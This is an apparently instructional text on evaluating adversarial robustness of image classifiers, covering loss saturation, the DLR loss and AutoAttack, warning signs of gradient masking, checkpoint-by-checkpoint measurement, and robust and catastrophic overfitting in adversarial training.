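| 20 | 2 × 10^−9 | Only the wrong classes' terms |
| 50 | 2 × 10^−22 | Only the wrong classes' terms |
| 110 | 2 × 10^−48 | Nothing |

When every entry of the gradient is 0, its sign is also 0, so PGD never moves from its random starting point. The measured robust accuracy is then the accuracy under random noise, which at a small radius is almost the clean accuracy.

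The limits are lower in some common set-ups. In 16-bit arithmetic, which people use to save time and memory, they are margins of about 8 and 17. Averaging the loss over a batch divides each image's gradient by the batch size, which lowers the second limit by about 7 for a batch of 1,000.

The convergence checks in the previous section can't detect this failure. An attack that doesn't move has the same success rate after 20 steps as after 2,000, so the curve of attack success against step count is flat, which looks like convergence. Random restarts only change the point where the attack is stuck.

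Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a published CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues. They ran 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss at a radius of 0.031. Nearly every entry of the gradient was zero, and the attack achieved almost nothing. When they divided all the model's scores by 10, 100 or 1,000, PGD became far more effective.

The average training loss gives a rough idea of whether the attack is at risk of failing on a model. At large margins $m$, the loss is about $e^{-m}$, so a loss of $10^{-7}$ corresponds to a margin of about 16. Scores often keep growing long after a model has fitted its training data, so the attack can work at an early checkpoint and fail at a late one. Measured robustness then rises even though true robustness has not changed.

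### Losses that do not saturate

Dividing the scores by a constant is the simplest fix, but the right constant differs from model to model. Running the whole attack in 64-bit arithmetic raises the two limits to margins of about 37 and 745, but slows the attack. Most evaluators instead replace the cross-entropy loss.

The negative margin contains no exponentials, so its gradient doesn't shrink as the model grows confident. Croce and Hein warn that a sufficiently extreme scale of the scores could still mask it. Their difference of logits ratio (DLR), mentioned earlier, does not have this weakness:

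$$\text{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{j\neq y} z_j}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. For the cat picture with scores of 4, 3 and 0, the DLR is −1/4. Multiplying the scores by 1,000 leaves the DLR unchanged but moves the negative margin from −1 to −1,000. The DLR lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified image and is positive only when the model is wrong. The denominator uses the third-highest score because dividing by the gap between the top two would make the ratio −1 for every correctly classified image, which would leave the attack no gradient to follow.

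Croce and Hein compared losses on 43 models trained for L-infinity robustness. With the best fixed-step version of PGD, average robust accuracy was 54.84% on cross-entropy, 50.42% on the negative margin and 50.47% on the DLR. Switching from cross-entropy to either of the other losses lowered measured accuracy by more than 4 points, while replacing the fixed step with Auto-PGD's shrinking one lowered it by only 1 to 2. The negative margin and the DLR were about equally good on average, but the DLR was the safer choice. Measured accuracy with the negative margin was 21 points higher than with the DLR in the worst case, and never more than 5 points lower.

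Targeting each wrong class in turn usually lowers the measured robust accuracy further. Croce and Hein ran the DLR attack without targets from five random starts, then ran a targeted version against the nine wrong classes that scored highest on the original image. The targeted version gave a lower robust accuracy on 35 of the 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The difference was mostly 1 to 4 points, but on one model it was 12.5. On MNIST the untargeted attack was usually slightly stronger.

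### AutoAttack

No single attack works on every model, so Croce and Hein combined four into AutoAttack. It has no settings for the user to choose, and it counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with one run of 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD on the targeted DLR loss, with 100 steps against each of nine classes.
- FAB, which looks for the nearest misclassified point, with 100 steps against each of nine classes.
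- Square Attack, a random search that looks only at the model's scores and uses no gradients, with up to 5,000 tries.

An image that survives all four has therefore withstood 1,900 gradient-based steps and 5,000 random changes.

AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of 49 published deterministic models. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the reported one, and the model's designers had used PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps. In nine further evaluations of randomized models, an adapted version of AutoAttack always gave a lower robust accuracy than reported, by more than 10 points in seven cases.

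The next table shows the results of the four attacks on five of the CIFAR-10 defences, at a radius of 8/255 or 0.031. The second column is Auto-PGD on cross-entropy and the third is Auto-PGD on the targeted DLR loss.

| Defence | Cross-entropy | Targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Originally reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
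| Adversarial training, stopped early (Rice and colleagues) | 57.00% | 53.43% | 53.83% | 61.37% | 53.42% | 58% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| Replacement for softmax cross-entropy in training (Pang and colleagues) | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Units that jump between values (Xiao and colleagues) | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

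On ordinary adversarially trained models, the gradient-based attacks roughly agree. For the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy alone was 0.7 to 4.1 points higher than under AutoAttack. A curve of PGD accuracy for such a model is therefore probably only a few points too high. The error can be much larger on other models, as the lower rows show. On the model of Pang and colleagues, the cross-entropy attack left 89.48% accuracy where the true figure is zero. Each of the other attacks also fell short on some models. At worst, accuracy was 59 points higher under FAB than under the best attack, 70 points higher under Square, and less than 12 points higher under the targeted DLR attack.

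AutoAttack's figure is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Xiao and colleagues' model uses units whose output jumps as the input changes, which makes gradients useless, and only Square Attack substantially lowered its accuracy. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack twice as many tries and ten restarts, accuracy on 500 images fell to 8.0%, compared with AutoAttack's 18.50%.

The RobustBench leaderboard uses AutoAttack as its standard test and also lists the best known accuracy, in case someone finds a stronger attack for a particular model. The two figures can differ by several points, as they do for the leaderboard entry described earlier. The leaderboard covered more than 120 defences by 2022, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), which describes an automatic search for combinations of attacks to replace choosing them by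 hand.

### Warning signs

Some results cannot occur if the attack works properly, so seeing one shows that the measurement is faulty even when the model's true robustness is unknown. Carlini et al. and Athalye et al. give similar lists of such results.

PGD should break at least as many images as FGSM. If it breaks fewer, it is probably stuck or taking steps too short to cross the box, as in the cybersecurity example in the previous section.

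An attack that uses gradients has strictly more information than one that doesn't, so it should lower accuracy more. On the model of Atzmon and colleagues, Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left 47.99% accuracy, while the gradient-based cross-entropy attack left 79.67%, a clear sign of gradient masking. Thermometer encoding showed the same sign before anyone had broken it. Adversarial examples computed on a different model reduced its accuracy to 67%, while its designers' own white-box attack reduced it only to 80%. Carlini and colleagues advise comparing attacks image by image as well as on average. Even when the gradient-based attack is stronger overall, the images that only the gradient-free attack breaks show where the gradient-based attack failed. Athalye and colleagues add random sampling to the comparison. If PGD finds no adversarial example for an image but 100,000 random points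 in the box include one, PGD has failed on that image.

Robust accuracy should fall to zero when the radius is large enough. At a radius of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so the model must give them all the same answer and can classify at most 10% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. At a radius of 1, the attacker can turn any image into any other, so accuracy should be zero unless the model always gives the same answer. Gomes removed the radius limit and found that PGD still left 4% accuracy on one published defence, Adversarial Interpolation, so the attack was failing on some images.

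Testing the attack at a huge radius can be misleading if the attack has a random start. The starting point is then an image buried in noise, which most models misclassify anyway, so a PGD attack whose gradients are all zero would seem to pass. Starting from the original image avoids the problem, because an attack that can't move leaves accuracy at its clean value.

How quickly accuracy falls at moderate radii also helps indicate whether the measured robustness can be trusted. Gomes found that raising the radius from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered accuracy under PGD only from 67.5% to 61.5% on Feature Scatter, but from 59.0% to 33.0% on a sounder model by Carmon and colleagues.

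A model can pass all of these tests even when PGD overestimates its robustness. Carlini and colleagues call their checklist neither necessary nor sufficient. For example, on the ordinary model with clipped weight updates, PGD beat FGSM by 42.5 points and the gradient-free SPSA by 29.5, and accuracy fell to zero without a radius limit. Yet the model's 11.5% robust accuracy at 8/255 was entirely an artefact of the attack.

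The evaluator can test for saturation directly by counting the images whose input gradient is exactly zero, then repeating the attack with the negative margin or the DLR loss in place of cross-entropy. Any image that breaks only under the new loss was never robust. If there are many such images, the original curve reflected the model's confidence as well as its robustness.

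## How is robustness measured from checkpoint to checkpoint?

A robustness curve compares checkpoints of one model, so only the weights should change from one point to the next. If the images or the attack's settings also change, a rise in the curve could be due to them rather than to the weights.

### The procedure

1. Choose 1,000 test images at random, with equal numbers from each class, and use the same images throughout.
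2. Fix the radii, the loss, the number of steps and the number of restarts. Make the step size the same fraction of every radius, such as ε/4.
3. Draw the random starting noise once for each image, radius and restart, and save it.
4. Save checkpoints during training, each a constant factor later than the last.
5. Load each checkpoint in evaluation mode and run the whole attack on it from the beginning.
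6. For every image, save the predicted class before and after the attack and the smallest radius at which the attack succeeded.

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, attacked the first 1,000 test images and measured clean error on the whole test set. Attacking a subset saves computation, but comparing the two errors also requires the clean error on the attacked images. Using the first 1,000 images is safe only if the test set isn't sorted by class.

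**Step size.** Using the same step size at every radius makes the attack weaker at larger radii. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) tracked the robustness of ordinarily trained networks at six radii from 0.03 to 0.20, with a step size of 0.0156. Except on MNIST, they took 10 steps, so the attack could change a pixel value by at most 0.156. At radii of 0.16 and 0.20, an attack starting from the centre of the box of allowed perturbations could not reach its faces.

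**Starting noise.** Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, fixed the attack's random seed so that the attack used the same starting points at every checkpoint. If the code skips misclassified images, however, resetting the seed can assign the same random numbers to different images at different checkpoints, so step 3 saves the noise itself.

**Spacing.** In one run by Humayun and colleagues, robust accuracy began to rise after about 10,000 training steps and almost reached clean accuracy by step 200,000. If 50 checkpoints were evenly spaced over that run, only two would fall in the first 10,000 steps. If they instead ran from step 10 to step 200,000, each about 22% later than the last, 35 would fall before step 10,000 and 15 after it.

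However, the last gap between checkpoints is about 37,000 steps long, and robustness can change much faster than that. Pan trained a network on one-step attacks and saw its accuracy under PGD-10 fall from 45% to 0.5% between one epoch and the next. Checkpoints every 25 batches showed that the drop took about 75 batches. If each checkpoint includes the states of the optimizer and the random number generator, an evaluator can resume training from it and save more often around a sudden change.

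Running the attack inside the training loop can alter training. Pan found that adding measurements changed which runs collapsed, because the measurements disturbed the sequence of random numbers that training used. Attacking the saved checkpoints afterwards avoids this.

**Evaluation mode** turns off dropout and makes batch normalisation use averages stored during training. In training mode, batch normalisation uses the statistics of the current batch, so each prediction would depend on the other images in it. The attack's forward passes would also change the stored averages.

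Some training methods also keep a running average of the weights, and the stored batch statistics may not match the averaged weights. One averaged model scored at chance level until Pan recomputed its batch statistics on 4,096 training images.

### Why each checkpoint needs a fresh attack

PGD finds perturbations for one particular set of weights. They still give a valid upper bound on a later checkpoint's true robust accuracy, but usually a looser one. If an evaluator computed perturbations once and reused them throughout training, measured accuracy would tend to rise as the weights moved away from those used in the attack, even if every checkpoint were equally fragile. The resulting curve would measure robustness to an attacker who has an old copy of the model.

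How long perturbations stay effective depends on the stage of training. In *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019) attacked models from three consecutive epochs and tested the perturbations on the model from the next epoch. The ratios of the error rates and of the losses on the old and new models were all above 0.93. Early in training, however, the weights change so much that perturbations tend to be useless for later epochs.

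Old perturbations can still serve as starting points for a new search. Zheng and colleagues carried perturbations through ten epochs of CIFAR-10 training, taking one attack step per epoch, and reached the same loss as 12 fresh steps on the final model. But an attack that accumulates steps this way gets stronger at later checkpoints, which biases the curve downwards over time. An evaluator who wants to use old perturbations should add them to a separate, stronger check and compute the main curve with the fresh attack only.

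### Robust accuracy, survival rate and consistency

The survival rate is the share of correctly classified images that the attack fails to break, so

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times \text{survival rate}$$

Robust accuracy can therefore rise while the survival rate falls, as in this example:

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean accuracy | 60% | 90% |
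| Survival rate | 50% | 40% |
| Robust accuracy | 30% | 36% |

Out of 1,000 images, the earlier model gets 600 right and 300 of those survive. The later model gets 900 right and 360 survive. The model is right under attack more often, although a correct answer is now more likely to break. The change in robust accuracy R splits into a part from clean accuracy C and a part from survival S:

$$\Delta R = \Delta C \cdot \bar{S} + \bar{C} \cdot \Delta S$$

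The bars denote averages over the two checkpoints. The gain in clean accuracy adds 30 × 0.45 = 13.5 points and the drop in survival subtracts 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 points, for a net rise of 6 points.

The survival rate can fall without any image becoming easier to break. Suppose the later model still classifies the original 600 images correctly and the same 300 survive, but only 60 of the 300 newly learned images do. The rate falls from 50% to 40% because the newly learned images survive less often than the original ones. To check whether the original images became easier to break, an evaluator can use the per-image results saved in step 6 to compare survival among the images that both checkpoints classify correctly.

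The size of the gap between models can also depend on the measure. At a radius of 0.1, Durgule's two adversarially trained models were 2.3 points apart in robust accuracy but 4.3 points apart in survival rate, because the more robust one had lower clean accuracy.

Consistency is the share of all images whose predicted class the attack leaves unchanged, whether the prediction was right or wrong. It is useful when clean accuracy changes a lot. Fahradyan and colleagues used it when they set a few unusually large internal values in trained networks to zero, which also lowered clean accuracy. In a small vision transformer, zeroing the four largest values lowered clean accuracy from 71.88% to 59.38% and consistency from 39.84% to 21.88%. Zeroing four random values lowered consistency only to 38.75%.

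An attack used to measure consistency should raise the loss for whichever class the model predicted. The usual attack raises the loss for the correct label instead. On a misclassified image, this pushes the model towards an answer it already gives, so the wrong prediction may stay the same only because the attack did not work against it.

Survival rate and consistency can also be high even if the network has learned nothing. An untrained network may assign nearly every image to the same class, and the attack rarely changes that prediction. Both measures are then close to 100%, while clean and robust accuracy on ten balanced classes are about 10%. Early points on either curve are hard to interpret without clean accuracy.

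| Question | Quantity |
| --- | --- |
| How often is the model right under attack? | Robust accuracy |
| How likely is a correct answer to withstand the attack? | Survival rate |
| Have the same correct answers become harder to break? | Survival among images that both checkpoints classify correctly |
| How often does the attack leave the answer unchanged, right or wrong? | Consistency |

### Noise

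The standard error, the typical size of the chance error from using a limited sample of images, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

for a measured share p of N images. With 1,000 images and a robust accuracy of 30%, it is 1.4 points. The survival rate is noisier because it uses only the correctly classified images. If 600 are correct and half survive, its standard error is 2.0 points.

Differences between checkpoints are more precise when both use the same images, because an image that is hard for one checkpoint is usually hard for the next. Let b be the share of images that fail at the first checkpoint and survive at the second, and c the share that do the reverse. The standard error of the change is then

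$$\text{SE}_{\text{change}} = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{N}}$$

Suppose robust accuracy on the same 1,000 images rises from 30% to 33% between two checkpoints because 50 images become robust and 20 stop being robust. The standard error of the change is 0.8 points, so the rise is 3.6 times its standard error. If each checkpoint used a different random sample of 1,000 images, the standard error would be 2.1 points, and a 3-point rise could easily be due to chance.

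These formulas leave out fluctuations in the weights during training and differences between training runs. In Pan's runs that did not collapse, accuracy under PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images dipped as far as 6.5 points below its previous best before recovering, so a change that lasts for several checkpoints is better evidence than a single jump. With one method, two of Pan's four CIFAR-10 runs ended at about 50.7% accuracy under AutoAttack and the other two at about 7.5%. Detecting this variation between runs requires training more models rather than attacking more images.

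### Cost

With 20 steps, 3 restarts and 50 checkpoints, 1,000 images need up to

$$1{,}000 \times 20 \times 3 \times 50 = 3{,}000{,}000$$

gradient computations. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so this equals 60 epochs of ordinary training. Measuring at four radii would take up to 240.

This is the worst case, in which every image survives the attack. If 30% survive and the rest are already misclassified or become misclassified within a few steps, the compute needed drops to about a third.

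Measuring robustness adds proportionally less compute to adversarial training than to ordinary training. *Exploring Model Robustness with Adaptive Networks and Improved Adversarial Training* notes that training on K-step PGD takes K + 1 times as much compute per iteration as ordinary training, so 60 epochs of ordinary training take about as much compute as 5.5 epochs of training on PGD-10.

*Exploring Model Robustness with Adaptive Networks and Improved Adversarial Training* (2020) adopts a fast method that takes roughly as much compute as ordinary training, so measuring robustness is again a large share of the total.

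### When the attack's strength changes

A fixed attack may not be equally strong at every checkpoint. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD succeeds less often on images whose smallest adversarial perturbation is just below ε. If training raises that minimum to just below ε for many images, measured robust accuracy rises even though true robust accuracy stays the same.

Suppose clean accuracy is 90% and true robust accuracy is 30% at two checkpoints, so 60% of the images are correctly classified but breakable at each. If PGD breaks 95% of those at the first checkpoint and 80% at the second, measured robust accuracy rises from 33% to 42% only because the attack became less effective.

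Accuracy under a weak attack can rise while accuracy under a stronger one falls. During the collapse that Pan recorded, accuracy rose to 86% under three steps of PGD but fell sharply under ten.

The remedy is to run a stronger attack at selected checkpoints. A reasonable minimum is the first checkpoint, the last and about five in between, chosen before anyone has seen the curve. The evaluator can then add the peak and the checkpoints on either side of any steep change. AutoAttack is a suitable choice, and it only needs to run on the images that PGD failed to break. The warning signs described earlier, such as FGSM breaking more images than PGD, take little enough compute to check at every checkpoint.

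The important result is how the gap between the two attacks changes across checkpoints. If the gap stays constant, the PGD curve is too high but has the right shape. If it grows, as it can in adversarial training, part of the curve's rise is an artefact. In the example above, a stronger attack that broke 98% and then 95% of the breakable images would report 31.2% and 33%, revealing most of the false rise.

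PGD and AutoAttack can agree closely on models without gradient masking. Pan compared which of 500 images survived PGD-20 with five restarts and which survived AutoAttack, and found a rank correlation of 0.984.

### Choosing a checkpoint

People often use the curve to choose which checkpoint to keep. If they choose the one with the highest robust accuracy on the test set and report that accuracy, the result is biased upwards, because the highest score is partly due to chance. If ten checkpoints all had a true robust accuracy of 50% and were each tested on a separate random sample of 1,000 images, the best would score about 52.4% on average. The bias is smaller when all the checkpoints are tested on the same images, because they share most of the sampling error.

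The standard solution is to choose the checkpoint using a validation set, a group of images held out from both training and the final test. Rice, Wong and Kolter held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images for this purpose in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020). The checkpoint they chose had a robust error of 46.9% on the test set, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that was best on the test set itself. The bias from choosing on the test set was therefore at most 0.2 points.

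Comparing one method's best checkpoint with another's last can be very misleading, because robust accuracy often falls late in adversarial training. When Rice and colleagues reran TRADES, a well-known variant of adversarial training, its robust error was 44.1% at the checkpoint that did best on the test set and 50.6% at the end. A rival method judged only at its last checkpoint could look 6.5 points worse for that reason alone.

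A validation set doesn't help if the attack fails, because choosing the highest score favours the checkpoints where the attack works worst. One checkpoint that Pan selected had 43.2% accuracy under PGD-10 on the validation set and 7.5% under AutoAttack. Testing the few best checkpoints with a stronger attack, still on validation images, would catch such a case before the final choice. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) uses PGD on a validation set after every epoch to decide when to stop, and uses Auto-PGD and AutoAttack only for the final models.

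In another of Pan's collapsed runs, validation accuracy under PGD-10 stayed at 59.2% while test accuracy under PGD-50 fell to 25.6%. Pan concludes that the model had memorised the validation distribution, which no validation measurement could detect. But the attacks differed as well as the images, so the extra 40 steps may explain some or all of the gap. Running PGD-50 on the validation images would separate the two explanations.

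## What do the curves show when a model is trained on adversarial examples?

In adversarial training, robust accuracy usually rises at first and then may fall in one of two ways. In robust overfitting, it declines over many epochs on test images while still rising on training images. In catastrophic overfitting, it drops to about zero within roughly one epoch on both training and test images. Often neither problem is visible in clean accuracy, so researchers discovered both by attacking the model throughout training.

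### Robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, using 10 steps of PGD with a radius of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255. They started the learning rate at 0.1 and divided it by 10 at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on the test set peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first learning rate cut and fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the error on perturbed training images kept shrinking.

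The same thing happened on the other three datasets. The table shows accuracies converted from the reported error rates. The final figures are averages over the last five epochs.

| Dataset | Radius | Robust, best checkpoint | Robust, final | Clean, best checkpoint | Clean, final |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
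| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

On the first three datasets, clean accuracy rose slightly while robust accuracy fell by 6.6 to 8.2 points. The survival rate on CIFAR-10 dropped from 66% to 56%, so the attack changed a larger share of the model's correct answers to wrong ones.

The 22.8-point fall on ImageNet is weaker evidence because Rice and colleagues continued training a published model without knowing how long its makers had already trained it, and robust accuracy fluctuated a lot over the last epochs. Clean accuracy also fell by 13.5 points, which accounts for about 6 of the 22.8 points if we split the change as in the previous section.

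The learning-rate cut affects when robust accuracy starts to decline, but it isn't the only trigger. On SVHN, where the learning rate started at 0.01, the decline began before any cut. Rice and colleagues also tried four smoother schedules on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy still declined under all of them, and none reached as high a peak as the schedule with sudden cuts. Widening the network improved both the best and the final checkpoint, but a large gap remained between them at every width.

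### What early stopping recovers

Early stopping keeps a checkpoint from before the decline, so it recovers the peak of the curve but can't raise it. Rice and colleagues compared it with other remedies on a smaller network, a ResNet-18, again on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Remedy | Robust, best checkpoint | Robust, final |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early stopping on a validation set | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| Penalty on the absolute size of the weights | 51.4% | 47.0% |
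| Penalty on the squared size of the weights | 53.6% | 44.8% |
| Cutout (masking a square of each training image) | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup (training on blends of two images) | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| 500,000 extra images, labelled by an ordinary classifier | 59.8% | 52.9% |

The final figure for early stopping is the accuracy of the checkpoint chosen using the validation set. No other remedy did better when training ran to the end. Extra images raised peak accuracy by more than 6 points, but accuracy then varied so much between epochs that the final average was no better than with early stopping. Training with extra data therefore still requires selecting a checkpoint.

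Early stopping also undermined claims that newer methods beat plain PGD training. The paper that introduced TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, reported 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, about 10 points more than the published figure for plain PGD training. But its code stopped training at epoch 76, one epoch after the first learning-rate cut. When Rice and colleagues stopped plain PGD training at its best checkpoint, it reached 57.7% with the same architecture and 20-step attack. Under their own slightly stronger attack, plain PGD training scored 56.8% and TRADES 55.0%.

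This comparison is fair because each score comes from the method's best checkpoint on the test set. Much of the apparent progress had come from comparing one method near its peak with another after it had declined. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping alone could match nearly all the recent gains over plain PGD training.

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes robust overfitting as a central failure of adversarial training, and notes that early stopping and averaging the weights over training only partly relieve it.

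### Catastrophic overfitting

Training on FGSM examples is much faster than training on PGD examples, but it had a reputation for producing models that PGD breaks easily. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) showed that these models are often robust for part of training and then suddenly lose their robustness, and named this catastrophic overfitting.

They trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255 and tested them with 50 steps of PGD and 10 restarts.

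| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes of training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM, no random start, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 |
| Same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 8 |
| FGSM, random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 |
| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 |
| Same, stopped early | 70.93% | 40.38% | 9 |
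| PGD-7 | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 |

The collapsed models have some of the highest clean accuracies in the table. Stopping early preserved much of the robustness but lowered clean accuracy by about 15 points, because the collapse came before the models had finished learning.

Wong and colleagues detected the collapse by running five steps of PGD on a single batch of training images at the end of each epoch. This works because a collapsed model has no robustness on its training images either. The same check would miss robust overfitting, since accuracy on perturbed training images keeps rising.

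Andriushchenko and Flammarion, in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded one collapse in detail, also on a ResNet-18 at 8/255. Around epoch 23 of 30, test accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average PGD loss had never exceeded 1.05 times the average FGSM loss. Plotting only FGSM accuracy would have made the model look twice as robust just as it lost all its robustness.

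### How one step stops being enough

FGSM is reliable only while the loss is close to linear within the box, as it is early in training. In a ResNet-18, gradient alignment starts at about 0.85, and FGSM examples are at first almost as damaging as PGD examples. But the training loss depends only on the point that FGSM selects, so weights that lower the loss there and raise it elsewhere in the box improve the training loss as much as weights that make the model robust. Once the loss becomes nonlinear in this way, FGSM steps past the worst points, as in the two-input example, and training no longer corrects the errors at those points.

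Wong and colleagues found signs of this in the perturbations. On a model that has not collapsed, PGD changes most pixels by close to the limit of ±ε. On a collapsed model, more of the changes fall between zero and the limit, a size that a full FGSM step never produces.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, using FGSM at 10/255, to see what changes inside it. Its robustness collapsed around epoch 6. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies pixel noise, and its weights kept growing while the other filters' did not. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse. The researchers could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

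Wong and colleagues thought a random start helps because it exposes the network to more varied perturbations, including ones inside the box. The same study, by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, tested this by forcing every PGD training example to a corner of the box. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% for normal PGD training, so variety made no difference.

They argue that a random start helps because it makes the perturbations shorter. If the step size is α = aε and the point is then clipped to the box, the typical (root-mean-square) change per pixel value is

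$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{1}{3}+\frac{a^2}{2}-\frac{a^3}{6}}$$

For a = 1.25, the setting that Wong and colleagues recommend, the formula gives a perturbation size of 0.89ε, or about 7/255 at a radius of 8/255. The gradient has less room to change over a shorter perturbation. At a = 2, the step size at which the model in the table collapsed, the formula gives exactly ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion removed the random start and cut the FGSM step to 7/255. With early stopping, robust accuracy was 45.35%, against 45.60% with a random start and 36.35% with a full step of 8/255.

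A more direct test is to keep the loss linear and see whether the collapse disappears. GradAlign does this by adding a penalty for low gradient alignment to the training loss. With it, FGSM training did not collapse even at 32/255 or over 200 epochs at 8/255, although it took about three times as long as plain FGSM. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) reached a similar result by adding noise to the training images, and attributes the benefit to better local linearity rather than to the more varied data.

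More recent work tries to explain why training drives networks into this state. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a planted pattern that makes a model give a fixed response. On this view, the network learns to respond to the FGSM perturbation itself. That would fit the 86.7% accuracy on FGSM images, which is about the clean accuracy of such models. Pan instead attributes the collapse to a drift in the weights that the training loss doesn't reveal. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) links both kinds of overfitting, as well as ordinary overfitting, to networks suddenly becoming very confident on particular training images.

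### Does the training attack get weaker?

Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Overfitting or Underfitting?*, argue that "overfitting" is the wrong name for both patterns. In their view, robustness falls because the attack used in training gets weaker relative to the strongest possible attack. Updating the weights to reduce the training loss favours weights that the attack works poorly against, and the usual training procedure does not strengthen the attack in response.

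They measured the weakening as the gap between the loss that a stronger attack reaches and the loss that the training attack reaches on the same model:

$$G = L(x+\delta_{\text{strong}},\,y) - L(x+\delta_{\text{train}},\,y)$$

For a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10, the gap between FGSM and PGD-10 was small until epoch 20 and rose sharply at epoch 21. In that epoch, accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 44.36% to 0%. Li and colleagues also tested the FGSM perturbations on a separate network trained with PGD-10. From epoch 21 on, the perturbations did no more damage than random noise. When training could adjust FGSM's step size and starting point to increase the loss, the fall in robustness largely disappeared.

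The model fails under PGD on its training images, so the problem is a failure of the attack used in training rather than poor generalisation to test images. This is strong evidence about catastrophic overfitting, and it agrees with the local linearity account.

The case is weaker for robust overfitting. Li and colleagues trained a network with PGD-10 and saw accuracy under PGD-20 fall from 47.43% at epoch 30 to 31.71% at epoch 200. For a network trained with PGD-5, the gap in loss between PGD-5 and PGD-20 kept growing during training. But this gap can grow without the weaker attack missing more errors. If all of a model's scores double, the loss on badly misclassified images roughly doubles, and so does the difference between the two attacks' losses, even though no prediction has changed.

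A weaker attack alone also can't easily explain the results of Rice and colleagues. They used the same kind of attack on training and test images, so if PGD-10 had simply become less effective, it would have broken fewer images in both sets. Instead, it broke fewer training images and more test images. The attack could have weakened only around the training images, but that would itself be a form of overfitting. Adding 500,000 images removed most of the steady decline without any change to the attack, which is further evidence against the weaker-attack explanation. In theory too, robust learning can need far more labelled data than ordinary learning, even in simple models, as *Does Order Matter* (2026) notes.

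Results with GradAlign further separate the two explanations. GradAlign keeps FGSM accurate, yet training for more than 30 epochs still slightly lowered robust accuracy on test images. Rice and colleagues also found robust overfitting in FGSM training that had not collapsed, with robust accuracy falling from 46.3% to 40.2% at a reduced step size of 7/255.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, measured directly how well the training attack solves its problem. Their measure is the largest further rise in loss that a linear approximation predicts within the box. If g is the gradient at the perturbed image and δ is the perturbation, it equals

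$$c = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_1 - \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

When c is zero, the linear approximation offers no improvement. Suppose g is (3, −1, 0.5), the radius is 0.1 and the attack has stopped at (0.1, 0.1, 0.1). Then c = 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.2, which is the gain from moving the second value to −0.1.

Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with PGD-10 at 8/255 and computed c at epochs 10, 60 and 100 of 120. By this measure, the attack came much closer to a solution at epoch 10 than at epoch 60, which supports the claim that it gets less effective. But c was almost the same at epochs 60 and 100, so the attack did not keep weakening later in training, when robust overfitting usually appears. Replacing PGD with FGSM for the first 20 epochs improved the final robustness, so a weaker attack early in training can help.

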